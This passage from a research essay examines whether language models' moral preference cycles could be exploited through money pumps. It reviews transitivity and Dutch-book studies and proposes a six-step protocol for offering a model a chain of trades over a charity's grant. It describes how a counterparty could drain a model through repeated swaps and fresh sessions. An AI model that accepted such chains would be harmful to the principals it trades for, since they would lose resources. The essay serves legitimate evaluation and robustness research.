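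The remaining eight entries are four triples that were cyclic in both orders. Three of the four involve authority, emotional care and loyalty. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek share one of them, at the second severity level:

- a staff member talks loudly and interrupts the mayor's speech;
- a boy tells a woman that she looks just like her overweight bulldog;
- a former US general says publicly that he would never buy any American product.

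This was the only cyclic triple in GPT-5.2's 12 sets, and the only one that DeepSeek showed whichever order the situations came in. Of the four combinations of model and severity level that gave the same result in both orders, two gave a stable ranking and two gave this cycle. GPT-5.2 made the most orderly moral comparisons in the study, but it also has one of the best candidates for a stable cycle.

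Wasson and colleagues list the principles in the cycle but not the probabilities, so readers can't tell from the list whether the cycle runs in the same direction both times. If it does, the model kept all three preferences when the options swapped positions, and a tester could build a sequence of trades on them. If the direction reverses, all three answers changed with the layout, and the model was responding to position. The probabilities are public, so anyone can check the direction and see how strong each preference is.

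### Averaging hides cycles and also creates them

Many evaluations average a model's answers over examples before looking for structure. Wasson and colleagues did this too, averaging each model's 12 probabilities for each pair of principles. After averaging, four of the five models had a majority ranking and fitted a mixture of rankings. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, much as most people did in an earlier study of human judgments.

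An averaged ranking shows which principles a model tends to favour over many examples, but not what the model will do with a particular offer. Gemini's averaged answers fitted a mixture of rankings, but none of its 12 individual sets did. A company that tested its model using averaged answers could conclude that the model had no cycles when a counterparty could find several.

Wasson and colleagues say that the averaged rankings match no individual set, but their detailed results contain one exception. GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches the ranking it gave, in both orders, at the fourth severity level.

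Averaging sets of answers can also produce cycles that no single set contains. In the paper's example, a model picks x over y, y over z, and x over z with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set of answers, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The first set gives the ranking x, y, z and the second gives y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so the model appears to favour x over y, y over z, and z over x. This may have happened with Llama 4, whose averaged answers contain 11 cyclic triples although no single set of its answers has more than five. An exploiter who relied on those averages would look for cycles that the model might never show in practice.

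Averaging over the two orders of the *same* pair is much safer. It removes any constant bias towards the first or second option without changing the content of the question. A cycle that runs in the same direction in both orders remains after averaging.

### Rejecting a better version of the same thing

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked for incoherence by improving one of the options. They started with statements about the world and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, varying a single property, to form what they call a ladder. Human reviewers revised some of the ladders. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the seven versions in each ladder were in a clear order, which left 100 of the 146 ladders.

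Each model compared every version on a ladder with the same 30 statements from outside it, judging each pair 20 times, ten in each order. For one ladder and one outside statement, the results form a curve of seven choice probabilities, from the worst version to the best. If the model's preferences are coherent, this curve should never fall. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and the main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share that never fell.

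A fall may reveal a cycle. Suppose the model chooses the original statement, A, over the outside statement, B, but chooses B over A+, an improved version of A. If it also prefers A+ to A, its preferences form a cycle. When the models compared two versions of a statement directly, they preferred the improved one about 97% of the time on average.

A cycle like this would be unusually easy to exploit. Gustafsson's pump needs a slightly worse copy of the option the agent started with, and here A is already a slightly worse copy of A+. A model that holds A+ would swap it for B, then swap B for A. After these two trades it would hold something it ranks below what it had, even if the counterparty charged no fee.

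Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 had strictly monotone curves only 41.3% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the family, 25.3%. A curve can fail this test without containing a cycle. Suppose a model chooses A over B in all 20 trials and A+ over B in 19. The curve drops, so it fails, but the model still favours both versions over B. A cycle requires the probability to drop from above one half to below it, so the share of failing curves is an upper limit on the share with cycles. Ajayi and colleagues define a measure that counts clear switches of this kind, but they don't report its values.

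The measure is also strict because a curve has six steps and fails if any one of them is a fall. If the steps were independent, a model that got each one right 91% of the time would pass on only about 57% of its curves. Small error rates compound in the same way in Wasson and colleagues' sets.

Ajayi and colleagues ran the 20 trials at temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time it sees the same prompt. Ten repetitions in each order may therefore provide little more information than one. A probability of one half would often mean that the model picked the same position in both orders, regardless of which option was there, and a drop from 1 to one half would mean that it picked the improved version in only one of the two orders.

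Only some of the statements are also about moral values. Twenty-nine of the ladders concern US politics and 15 concern personal finances, while 11 concern human well-being and four concern life and species. The models had to choose which state of the world they would prefer, with no mention of right and wrong in the prompt. Ajayi and colleagues found the lowest monotonicity for personal freedom and religion, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data on contested subjects. That's plausible, but those two categories contain only four ladders in total.

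### The effect of reasoning

Ajayi and colleagues ran six models both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Strict monotonicity without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model in the GPT-5.4 family, and it helped Nano, the smallest, most. With reasoning, Nano did about as well as the full-size GPT-5.4 with reasoning, and much better than the full-size model without it. Outside that family the gains were small, and GLM-4.5 got worse by almost nine percentage points. The reasoning settings also allowed different amounts of deliberation, capping output at 150 to 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models and at 3,000 for the others.

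A flat curve also passes the monotonicity test, since a model that always picks the outside statement, or always picks the ladder's version, has probabilities that never fall. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest monotonicity of any model, but only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant upward trend. All three GPT-5.4 models also had fewer significant trends with reasoning than without. Reasoning may therefore have made them firmer about which statement they preferred without making them more responsive to improvements. Greater firmness and greater responsiveness would each leave a counterparty with fewer cycles to exploit.

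Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, give broader support for the view that reasoning helps. They tested models against four axioms that together allow an agent's choices to be described as maximising expected utility, and models that reasoned before answering complied more often. The axioms are transitivity; completeness; continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in preference; and independence, which requires that an agent's preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed with the same third gamble. Tak and colleagues conclude that using models without reasoning in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded", because such models often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

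Their main score is the share of decisions that satisfied the axioms, so it can rise even if the number of cycles doesn't fall. Most of their study concerns risk, money and the influence of emotions, with little on moral trade-offs.

Wasson and colleagues tested models only without reasoning, and they call it an open question whether deliberation would make the models' preferences more transitive. Deliberation could well remove some of the cycles, since writing out reasons can make explicit what a model is weighing. But reasons can also produce cycles, as in the grant example, where the cycle came from sensible rules about severity and waiting time. If deliberation leads a model to apply rules like those more carefully, its cycle will become more stable.

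### Why other studies find coherent preferences

Several studies have reached more favourable conclusions. In an early one, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) applied revealed-preference tests to moral dilemmas to check whether models' choices could have come from maximising a stable utility function. Among about forty models, Seror found at least one from each major provider whose choices were nearly consistent with such a function. The models are now old, even these choices may have been somewhat inconsistent, and the result tells us little about each provider's other models.

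Ajayi and colleagues wrote their paper largely in response to *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). By their account, Mazeika's team found that models' forced choices between varied outcomes were transitive, could be represented by a utility function, and became more coherent as models grew. Ajayi and colleagues drew their statements from the same collection but found no gain in coherence with size. GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent than the full-size GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning.

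Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. None of the models used reasoning, yet their choices were almost perfectly transitive. Four scored 1.000, seven scored between 0.957 and 0.994, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest at 0.857.

These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because Buchanan and Foster scored individual triples, while Wasson and colleagues scored whole sets of 35. When scored by triple, about 98% of the moral comparisons were also transitive.

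Even that isn't quite a like-for-like comparison, because Buchanan and Foster scored a triple only if its first two comparisons pointed the same way, such as a over b and b over c. This rule keeps every cyclic triple but discards many transitive ones. If the order of the labels is unrelated to the model's ranking, the same rule would discard about two-thirds of Wasson and colleagues' transitive triples. Cycles would then make up about 5% of the remaining triples, for a score of roughly 0.95. That would put the moral comparisons near the bottom of the portfolio results.

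How a study handles option order also matters. Buchanan and Foster averaged each pair over both orders before scoring it, whereas Wasson and colleagues scored each order separately. Several of the portfolio models showed position bias, nearly always picking the same label when both options were the same portfolio. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among them, yet both scored 1.000 for transitivity.

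I suspect the largest difference lies in how close the options were.

Portfolios with stated returns and risks are often far apart, and a model that compares two numbers consistently will rank the portfolios consistently. Mazeika and colleagues' collection included sums of money from $1 to $100 million, which any model should be able to rank. Ajayi and colleagues removed items like these. Wasson and colleagues grouped their violations by severity, so that people's ratings within a group differed by at most about a point on a five-point scale. They didn't check whether the models also saw the violations in a group as close in severity. If the models did, many of the pairs would have been near ties, where a small effect of position or wording can decide the answer.

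A counterparty is therefore most likely to find cycles where the model's preferences are weakest. Those are also the preferences that a change of context could most easily reverse. Tak and colleagues found that telling a model to adopt an emotion modestly lowered its compliance with the axioms, and that stronger instructions lowered it more.

Buchanan and Foster's test of irrelevant alternatives is more directly relevant to a chain of offers. They added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others, which should not affect the choice between those two. It changed the odds of choosing one over the other in every model. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4, equivalent to a fifteenfold change in the odds, to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model. The extra portfolio mostly affected how strongly a model favoured one option,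 and changed which one it favoured only when the two were nearly tied. In a money pump, options that the model has already given up accumulate in the context and could have a similar effect. A shift that leaves a clear portfolio ranking unchanged could still reverse one of the close moral comparisons that a cycle depends on.

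## Whether a model's stated comparisons predict the trades it accepts

When a model ranks programme C above programme A, it compares two options it doesn't hold. To lose anything in a money pump, it would have to give up A, along with a treatment, to get C. Researchers have collected many comparisons from models but very few trades, so they usually assume that a model would act on its stated preferences.

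Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a language model's choices must form cycles because of the way it produces text, and that anyone can exploit those cycles. This gives a reason to expect problems with both the comparisons a model states and the trades it accepts. His argument doesn't depend on what the options are, so it would also apply to moral preferences.

### Why a next-word predictor might cycle

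Goldstein starts from the fact that a language model predicts the next word. It either outputs the most likely word, which he calls greedy selection, or samples from its probabilities. On this account, a model that has to choose between two actions produces whichever description of a choice is most likely to follow the question, without estimating what each action is worth.

He adds two assumptions. One is that an ideally rational model would be semantically coherent, meaning that its probabilities depend on what sentences mean and not on how someone words them. If it answers "yes" to "is A true?" with probability 0.4, it must answer "no" to "is A not true?" with probability 0.4. For choices, this means that the answers to all the pairwise questions come from a single set of probabilities over complete rankings. The other assumption is that the model is uncertain, so it spreads its probability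 over several rankings. Goldstein's example has four:

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The probability that this model chooses A over B is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B, which is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. (Goldstein's text gives 0.8, but his table makes it 0.6.) The probability is also 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for B over C, and 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 for C over A. With greedy selection, the model always picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices form a cycle even though every ranking in the table is transitive, just as a committee's majority votes can form a cycle when each member has a consistent ranking.

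The cycle appears because the model picks the most likely answer to each question separately. A person who is unsure can average instead. Goldstein imagines someone who thinks the chance of an event is 30% with probability 0.4, 10% with probability 0.3, and 20% with probability 0.3. When asked for the chance, she reports the weighted average, 21%, rather than the most likely figure, 30%. An agent unsure how to rank A, B and C could also average, for example by giving two points for first place and one for second. Each option in the table would then average one point, so the agent would be indifferent among all three and wouldn't pay to swap any of them.

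Goldstein then asks whether the model would pay a small price to have A rather than B, B rather than C, and C rather than A. If its answers follow the table, it agrees each time. To pump a model that starts with A, the counterparty has to sell it C, then B, then A again, as in Gustafsson's version. Goldstein's order would not work as a pump, because a model that has just bought A has no C to exchange for B.

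Preferring C to A is different from being willing to pay to switch from A to C, so a model could be semantically coherent and still give answers about payment that don't follow the table. Goldstein derives the cycle in the comparisons and assumes that the trades will match.

### Whether real models fit the argument

Uncertainty doesn't always produce a cycle. Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, 0.3 to B, A, C, and 0.3 to B, C, A. Its most likely answers are B over A, B over C, and A over C, which are transitive. And if a model gives more than half its probability to one ranking, greedy selection always follows that ranking. Goldstein's derivation shows only that some ways of spreading probability over rankings lead to cycles, although he describes models' preferences as "guaranteed to be intransitive". He concedes that the extent of the problem depends on how uncertain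 models are and how much the possible rankings agree.

He also claims that a model that samples its answers is open to a money pump as soon as it gives some probability to two different rankings, because its answers will then violate transitivity. But a model can be pumped even if its answers never form a cycle. For example, a model divided between the rankings A, B, C and A, C, B always puts A first, which rules out a cycle. It still sometimes picks B over C and sometimes C over B, so a counterparty can sell it each in turn. Suppose it picks B nine times in ten, and a small price doesn't change that. A counterparty who can repeat refused offers in fresh sessions would need about 11 offers, on average, to move the model from B to C and back.

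In experiments, models' choices have often been more consistent than Goldstein's argument suggests. The 12 models Buchanan and Foster tested made almost perfectly transitive portfolio choices. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) reports that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 generally satisfied transitivity, and that violations occurred only in the versions Meta had tuned for chat or for following instructions. If predicting the next word were enough to cause cycles, the untuned versions should have had them too. However, a model that split its answers evenly on every pair could also pass a test of transitivity, so passing may be weak evidence that the untuned versions had a ranking at all.

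Goldstein describes cycles in semantically coherent models, whose answers would fit a mixture of rankings. The moral comparisons in Wasson and colleagues' study also contain cycles, but none of the sets with cycles fit such a mixture. In those sets, the models' probabilities were themselves inconsistent from one question to the next.

Goldstein treats semantic coherence as an ideal and accepts that real models fall short of it. He mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can't name her when asked who the first woman in space was. GPT-4 did this much less often than GPT-3. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a related test of whether a model assigns a probability to an event itself or only to a particular description of it.

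Goldstein also considers a model that gives up semantic coherence to make its choices consistent. It could answer questions about A and B, and about B and C, from its ordinary probabilities, and then force its answer about A and C to agree with them. He expects training to work against this, because the model would predict human writing less accurately. If people often choose C over A, a model that never predicts that choice will make more errors. He leaves open whether any procedure could force this kind of agreement across a whole language.

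Goldstein also defends the uncertainty assumption by pointing to how models are trained. Human writing is varied, so a model that predicts it well will spread its probability over several answers. Developers also penalise extreme predictions to stop models from fitting their training data too closely. But they train models to give answers that people prefer, too. Goldstein treats this training as irrelevant to his argument, but it could matter a great deal, because it can make a model nearly certain of one answer even if human writing is divided. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model (trained it further on a particular task) to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched the target. Nobody seems to have shown that a developer could do the same for moral preferences.

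### The agent of the model and the agent of the context

Goldstein's result applies when the model gets each question in a separate conversation. If all the questions come in one conversation, he thinks the barrier may disappear. For example, suppose a model has assigned 30% to A and 40% to B, where A and B can't both be true. A very powerful model could be certain enough of the laws of probability that, given those earlier answers, it would have to assign 70% to "A or B". Similarly, if it has already chosen A over B and B over C, it could choose A over C to be consistent.

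He therefore distinguishes two meanings of "the agent". The agent of the model would have preferences that belong to the underlying model and appear in every conversation. The agent of the context exists only within one conversation, where the model's early answers shape its later ones. A single model could produce many agents of the context with different preferences, depending on how it answered the first few questions.

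Goldstein compares the agent of the context to a resolute chooser, who settles on a plan and keeps to it. He isn't sure whether its first choices give it coherent preferences, or whether its preferences are still cyclic and the earlier choices override the later ones. Gustafsson thinks resolute choice has serious problems as an escape from money pumps, even for an agent who can manage it.

It's also unclear which part of its earlier behavior a model would stay consistent with. Suppose it has swapped A for C, then C for B, and the counterparty now offers A in exchange for B and a small fee. Its earlier choices imply that it ranks B above A, so refusing would be consistent with that ranking. But it has also accepted every offer so far, and someone who has said yes twice may well say yes again, so a next-word predictor could continue the conversation either way.

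If the three swaps of the charity's grant, from A100 to C99 to B98 to A97, take place in three separate sessions, each session ends with an option the model prefers to the one it started with, and no session includes both A100 and A97. No agent of the context has an own-standards loss, because none could have kept an option it ranks above its final one. Similarly, Rabinowicz's husband and wife lose their money between them, although each makes only trades that he or she wants.

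The charity has still lost three treatments, whether or not the model has lost anything. If the same model made all three choices and would rank A100 above A97 in any fresh context, it seems reasonable to say that the model has lost something too. But this assumes that the model has preferences that last from one session to the next, and Goldstein thinks that incoherent choices may prevent it from having desires at all.

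Separate sessions also help the counterparty because it can open a new one after each refusal and offer the swap again. If the model accepts each swap with probability 0.6 and keeps no record of earlier offers, the counterparty would complete the loop after five offers on average. The charity could make this harder by including the history of the grant in every session.

Goldstein thinks this could be useful, because people might be able to take resources from a dangerous AI by offering it trades in separate sessions, even if it knew it could be exploited. He suggests that short conversations could help, since a model's preferences may stabilize over a long one. The charity, by contrast, wants its model to be hard to exploit.

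### Experiments with money, risk and probability

The closest thing to a direct test outside morality may be a 2025 chapter by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, *Dutch books and money pumps*. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) reports their observation that models' incoherent probabilities can be directly exploited through Dutch books, and their intransitive preferences through money pumps. It is unclear from his brief account whether they led a model through a series of trades or calculated its losses from its stated preferences.

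Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did the second of these for probabilities. They asked 15 models how likely it was that a stock's return would fall in various ranges, usually asking each question in a separate session. Then they calculated the largest profit someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. In one example, the model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. A bettor who bought the first two bets and sold the combined one, with a third of a dollar on each, would gain about 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

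The average guaranteed profit per dollar of bets was about 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. But no model bought or sold anything. Andrews and Sarkar say that the predictions are "not tradable" and that the profits measure incoherence, not financial returns. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* also describes their Dutch books as only a measurement.

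Their study bears on Goldstein's argument. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times, so random sampling explains little of its incoherence. A model can evidently contradict itself across sessions while showing hardly any of the uncertainty that Goldstein's derivation requires.

Andrews and Sarkar also partly support his view that a shared context helps. When they asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 next-day events at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. But the model saw every question before it answered any of them, whereas a counterparty running a money pump reveals one offer at a time. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced incoherence, but pairing less closely related events increased it. Adding irrelevant remarks to a question, such as that the requester's phone battery was at 70%, often made the answers less coherent, and the worst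 remarks increased incoherence about tenfold. A counterparty could easily include such remarks in a negotiation.

Economists have a similar way to calculate losses from inconsistent choices without anyone making the trades that would cause them. As Andrews explains, a money-pump index measures how much money an adversary could in principle extract from someone, based on the bundles of goods that person chose at different prices.

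Puutio and Do collected 1,600 completions from GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, GPT-Mini and DeepSeek, and looked for violations of expected utility theory and related standards. They tested what they called "sequential rationality" with a Prisoner's Dilemma rather than a money pump. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Puutio and Do checked whether the models cooperated in the last round, when there is no future cooperation to protect. They report an average violation rate of 32% on this task, compared with 36% for independence, 34% for consistency over time and 33% for framing effects.

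Cooperating in the last round isn't necessarily a mistake, since a player may care about the other player's outcome. It also isn't evidence about whether a model would accept a cycle of trades, and the models tested are now old.

A preregistered experiment from 2026 comes closer to measuring the difference between comparing and trading. It used 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. In each of the 28 main pairs of gambles, one gave a better chance of a smaller prize and the other a worse chance of a larger prize. In separate calls, each model picked the gamble it preferred and gave a selling price for each one. A model with stable preferences should put the higher price on the gamble it prefers.

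In the main version, the models' choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. In most of these disagreements, the model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. This happened 38.9% of the time at the lowest settings and 25.4% at the highest. Disagreement was rare in eight further pairs where one gamble was clearly better, so the models could compare gambles when there was no trade-off.

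Some disagreement would arise by chance, because the models' answers vary. But even the most favourable matching of choices with prices would have left disagreement of 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. The experimenter describes the paper as a work in progress and doesn't claim to know what causes the pattern. One suggestion is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while setting a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

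A counterparty could try to exploit a disagreement like this. Suppose a model prices the safer gamble at $7 and the riskier one at $9, but chooses the safer one when asked to pick. The counterparty sells it the riskier gamble for $9, lets it exchange that for the safer one, and buys the safer one back for $7. The model ends up with no gamble and $2 less than it started with. However, nobody tried these trades, and the experiment collected only selling prices. A model that would sell the riskier gamble for $9 might not pay $9 to buy it.

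If prices and choices disagree in the same way for moral options, a test that uses one to predict the other will make wrong predictions. For example, a model's answer may depend more on how sick the patients are when it is asked which programme is better, and more on the number of people treated when it is asked how many treatments it would give up to change programmes.

Other researchers have compared what models say with what they choose, also without a series of trades. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* compares the probabilities that models report in diagnosis problems with the actions they choose, to see whether coherent beliefs and stable preferences could explain both. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked the answers against utilities estimated for the possible outcomes. In both studies the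 model makes a decision but doesn't give up anything it already holds.

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have traded moral options with a language model, whether in one conversation or across several. The claim that a model with a moral preference cycle would lose treatments in a money pump is therefore a prediction, and it might be wrong for at least three reasons.

### Attachment to what the model already holds

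People often demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to buy it, which economists call the endowment effect. A model might behave similarly, either because it learned the pattern from human writing or because it treats the existing plan as the default. The effect wouldn't show up in a pairwise comparison, because the model holds neither option.

Even a slight attachment to the option a model already holds could affect whether it accepts a trade. Buchanan and Foster allow for position bias by adding a constant to the difference between the scores of the two answers, and we can represent attachment in the same way. If a model picks C over A 60% of the time at temperature 1, the difference in scores is about 0.4. If holding A adds 0.5 to the score for keeping it, the probability that the model swaps A for C falls to about 48%. If the original probability was 90%, it falls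 only to about 85%. With the same attachment at every step, the chance of three acceptances in a row drops from 22% to 11% when the original probability is 60%, and from 73% to 60% when it is 90%.

Attachment would therefore protect a model most where its preferences are weak, which is also where the evidence suggests cycles are most common. A researcher who finds a cycle among near ties shouldn't expect it to survive once the model holds one of the options.

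A model trained to be helpful may have the opposite bias and tend to accept whatever the other party proposes, so that it would swap A for C and then, if asked, swap C for A. It could lose treatments this way without having a preference cycle, or even a clear preference between the two programmes. One version of the gambling experiment presented the gambles as things already owned, but it didn't involve giving one up in a series of exchanges.

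### Refusing to put a price on a moral good

A model may also rank moral options but refuse to trade one for another. It might answer that C's patients have the stronger claim but decline to give up one treatment to move the grant to them, objecting that nobody should bargain with patients' care.

Forced-choice tests leave little room for this response. The models in Wasson and colleagues' study put nearly all their probability on the two permitted answers, but they only had to say which of two acts was worse. Their readiness to answer doesn't show that they would accept a trade that required them to give something up.

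Goldstein sets aside replies that don't answer the question, such as those that begin "as an AI language model", because his result doesn't depend on them. They matter a great deal in a money pump. Suppose a model refuses to bargain on 30% of offers and accepts 90% of the rest. It would accept 63% of offers overall, and three in a row only 25% of the time, compared with 73% if it never refused to bargain.

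His account of how models choose gives a reason to expect such refusals. If a model produces the most likely response to a piece of text, its response to an offer to buy treatments will reflect how people write about such offers, which many do with disgust. The model could therefore answer C when asked which patients should come first, but refuse when asked to give up a treatment to help C's patients instead.

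A model may refuse to trade programme A with 100 treatments (A100) for programme C with 99 treatments (C99) for several reasons. It may be unable to compare the two, even though it can compare the programmes at equal numbers. It may prefer C99 but object to getting there through a trade. Or its developer may have trained it to avoid the subject. The researcher can learn more by asking the model to choose between A100 and C99 without mentioning a trade. If it picks C99 but refuses the trade, it probably objects to the trade itself.

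A model that rates an outcome as better but refuses to pay for it isn't necessarily incoherent. Someone can think it wrong to buy a better outcome, for example because the purchase treats patients as currency. But the model may be refusing only because of the word "pay", in which case it would agree at once if the counterparty called the same exchange an "adjustment". Its refusal would then give the charity very little protection.

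A model that always refused to give up treatments in a trade would be safe from this money pump, but it would also reject good trades. If giving up one treatment would redirect the other 99 from people with mild symptoms to people who would otherwise die, refusing would be a serious mistake.

### The role in the instructions

Researchers often ask a model for moral comparisons without giving it a role, but a model that trades will usually have one, such as negotiator for a charity. Andrews recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, because it isn't clear that answers from different roles ought to agree. A doctor and a budget officer, for example, can reasonably rank the same two programmes differently.

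Roles may also affect how consistent a model is. Andrews reports that when Wen (2025) gave models specialist roles, such as biotechnology expert or economist, they complied substantially less with a standard test of economic rationality. The test checks whether choices made at different prices could all come from one stable set of preferences. The same may not happen with moral choices, but a cycle measured without a role could disappear when the model has one, and a new cycle could appear.

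The instructions may also change whose preferences the model is acting on. If someone asks it which programme is better, it may give its own default view, but if the charity tells it to act on its behalf, the model should try to work out what the charity wants. It would probably be more reluctant to swap if told to protect the grant, and more willing if told to reach an agreement. Suppose a researcher collects comparisons without giving the model a role, and then tells it to negotiate for the charity. If it refuses to trade A100 for C99, she won't know whether it has changed its ranking of the programmes or is just following its instructions.

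## How to test a model with a sequence of moral trades

To show that a moral preference cycle can leave a model worse off, a researcher has to give the model one option, offer to trade it for the others in turn, and rule out other explanations for any loss. The protocol below is a proposal, and its numbers are calculated rather than measured.

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on preference cycles in two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The experiment was meant to test how strongly reflection pushes a model towards stable preferences, not whether someone can exploit unstable ones.

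The proposed test has six steps:

1. Ask the model to choose between every pair of options, in both orders and in several wordings.
2. Select the triples whose answers form a cycle.
3. Confirm each cycle with fresh answers to new wordings.
4. Find out how much the model values the concession.
5. Give the model one option and offer it the swaps one at a time.
6. Ask the model to compare its last position with its first.

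The example is again the charity's grant of 100 treatments, but the researcher now starts with 20 programmes instead of three so that she can search a larger set for cycles.

### Finding a cycle worth testing

Twenty programmes make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The researcher asks about each pair ten times, each time in a fresh context, and lists each programme first in five of them. She counts the model as preferring a programme only if it picks that programme at least seven times out of ten. These rules guard against the order effects that Wasson and colleagues found, because a model that always picked the first option would split every pair five to five.

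A search this wide will turn up cycles even in a model with no preferences at all. If every answer is a fair coin toss, a given programme has about a 17% chance of beating another at least seven times out of ten. A cycle needs three such results and can run in either direction, so the chance for any one triple is 2 × 0.172³, or about 1%. Over 1,140 triples, that makes nearly 12 cycles on average. If the researcher picks the most striking one and goes straight to the trades, she may well be testing a cycle that arose by chance.

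The researcher can filter out these chance cycles by repeating the test. A cycle that came from 50/50 choices has about a 0.5% chance of passing again in the same direction, so the expected number of false cycles falls from nearly 12 to about 0.06. A real cycle that the model follows 90% of the time at every step passes both rounds about 93% of the time. One that it follows only 60% of the time almost never does, so this search misses weak cycles. The researcher should also estimate the choice probabilities from the second round alone, because she selected these triples for their high numbers in the first.

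Asking again in the same words may not help, though, because the model may repeat its answers. Suppose a model has no view about any pair, but accidents of wording fix its answer to each prompt. It will favour a given programme in both orders one time in four. About 36 triples would then look like perfect cycles, and repeating the questions would produce the same 36 again. New wordings would expose nearly all of them, because each false cycle has a 1 in 64 chance of surviving one new wording in both orders and a 1 in 4,096 chance of surviving two.

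*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* presented each pair of gambles in both orders and in six wordings, with the chance of winning written as a fraction or a percentage and the prize written in three ways. Moral options are harder to reword, because a synonym can change the question. "Patients who have waited longest" and "patients who joined the queue first" describe almost the same people, but the second phrase suggests that passing them over would be unfair.

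Andrews recommends writing the formal problem first and then describing it in several ways. He would count a contradiction between two descriptions as a real violation of rationality. For a test of moral preferences, the researcher should be stricter and look for cycles that appear within each wording, since a cycle that appears only when wordings are mixed may have nothing to do with the patients.

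She could use Bayes factors to decide whether the second-round answers are cyclic, as the experimenters did for the gambles. The Bayes factor here is the probability of the answers under a statistical model that requires the choice probabilities to fit a ranking, divided by their probability under one that allows any choice probabilities. The experimenters treated a ratio below 0.316 as substantial evidence against a ranking, a ratio above 3.16 as substantial evidence for one, and anything between as inconclusive. The method can therefore also identify triples that the language model does rank, which the test needs as controls.

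The answer format needs checking too. Lucassen and colleagues made models answer trivia questions with a single "Yes" or "No", and chose questions so easy that a wrong answer probably meant the prompt was at fault. They found a surprising amount of inconsistency between prompts and between models, and no prompt worked perfectly in every setting. An equivalent check for trades is to offer the model 150 treatments in exchange for 100 in the same programme. A model that declines has probably misunderstood the task.

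### Setting the price

The concession has to be small enough not to reverse the model's preferences, but large enough that the model prefers not to make it three times. The researcher can look for a suitable size by trying several.

If each swap loses one treatment, she checks the four preferences that a losing loop requires: C99 over A100, B98 over C99, A97 over B98, and A100 over A97. If each swap loses five, she checks C95 over A100, B90 over C95, A85 over B90, and A100 over A85. She might use a loss of a given size only if the model picks A100 over the final grant at least 95% of the time and picks the new grant in each swap at least 80% of the time. These thresholds are arbitrary, so she should set them before seeing the answers.

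If no size of concession meets both conditions, the model has a cycle that a counterparty can't easily exploit, which is worth reporting. A larger grant may help, because taking five treatments out of 1,000 is a proportionally smaller concession than taking one out of 100.

She should ask these questions as plain comparisons, without mentioning a trade, so that she can interpret a later refusal.

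### Making the offers

In each offer, the researcher tells the model what it holds, what it would get, what the swap costs, and when the holding becomes final. The model answers "keep" or "swap", and the researcher varies which word comes first. She writes the offers in advance instead of letting a second model negotiate, because a persuasive negotiator could talk the model into a swap it would otherwise refuse. She keeps the model's role and the fate of the programmes not on offer the same throughout.

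She also decides in advance what happens after a refusal. The simplest rule is to end the session. She could instead repeat the offer, as a determined counterparty would, but any loss would then be much harder to interpret.

Each cycle goes through four arms, which differ in how much the model knows about the other trades:

| Arm | What the model can see at the third offer |
|---|---|
| One conversation | The earlier offers, its own replies, and any reasons it gave |
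| Fresh contexts | Only that it now holds B98 |
| Summary | That it holds B98, with a neutral list of the past swaps |
| Announced offers | The whole conversation, including a list of all three offers that it received at the start |

If the model completes the loop in fresh contexts but not in one conversation, something in the conversation stops it. If it also stops when given only the summary of its past trades, knowing about those trades is enough to stop it. If it continues with only the summary, its own earlier replies or reasons probably stopped it in the full conversation. The history could also have the opposite effect and make a third swap more likely.

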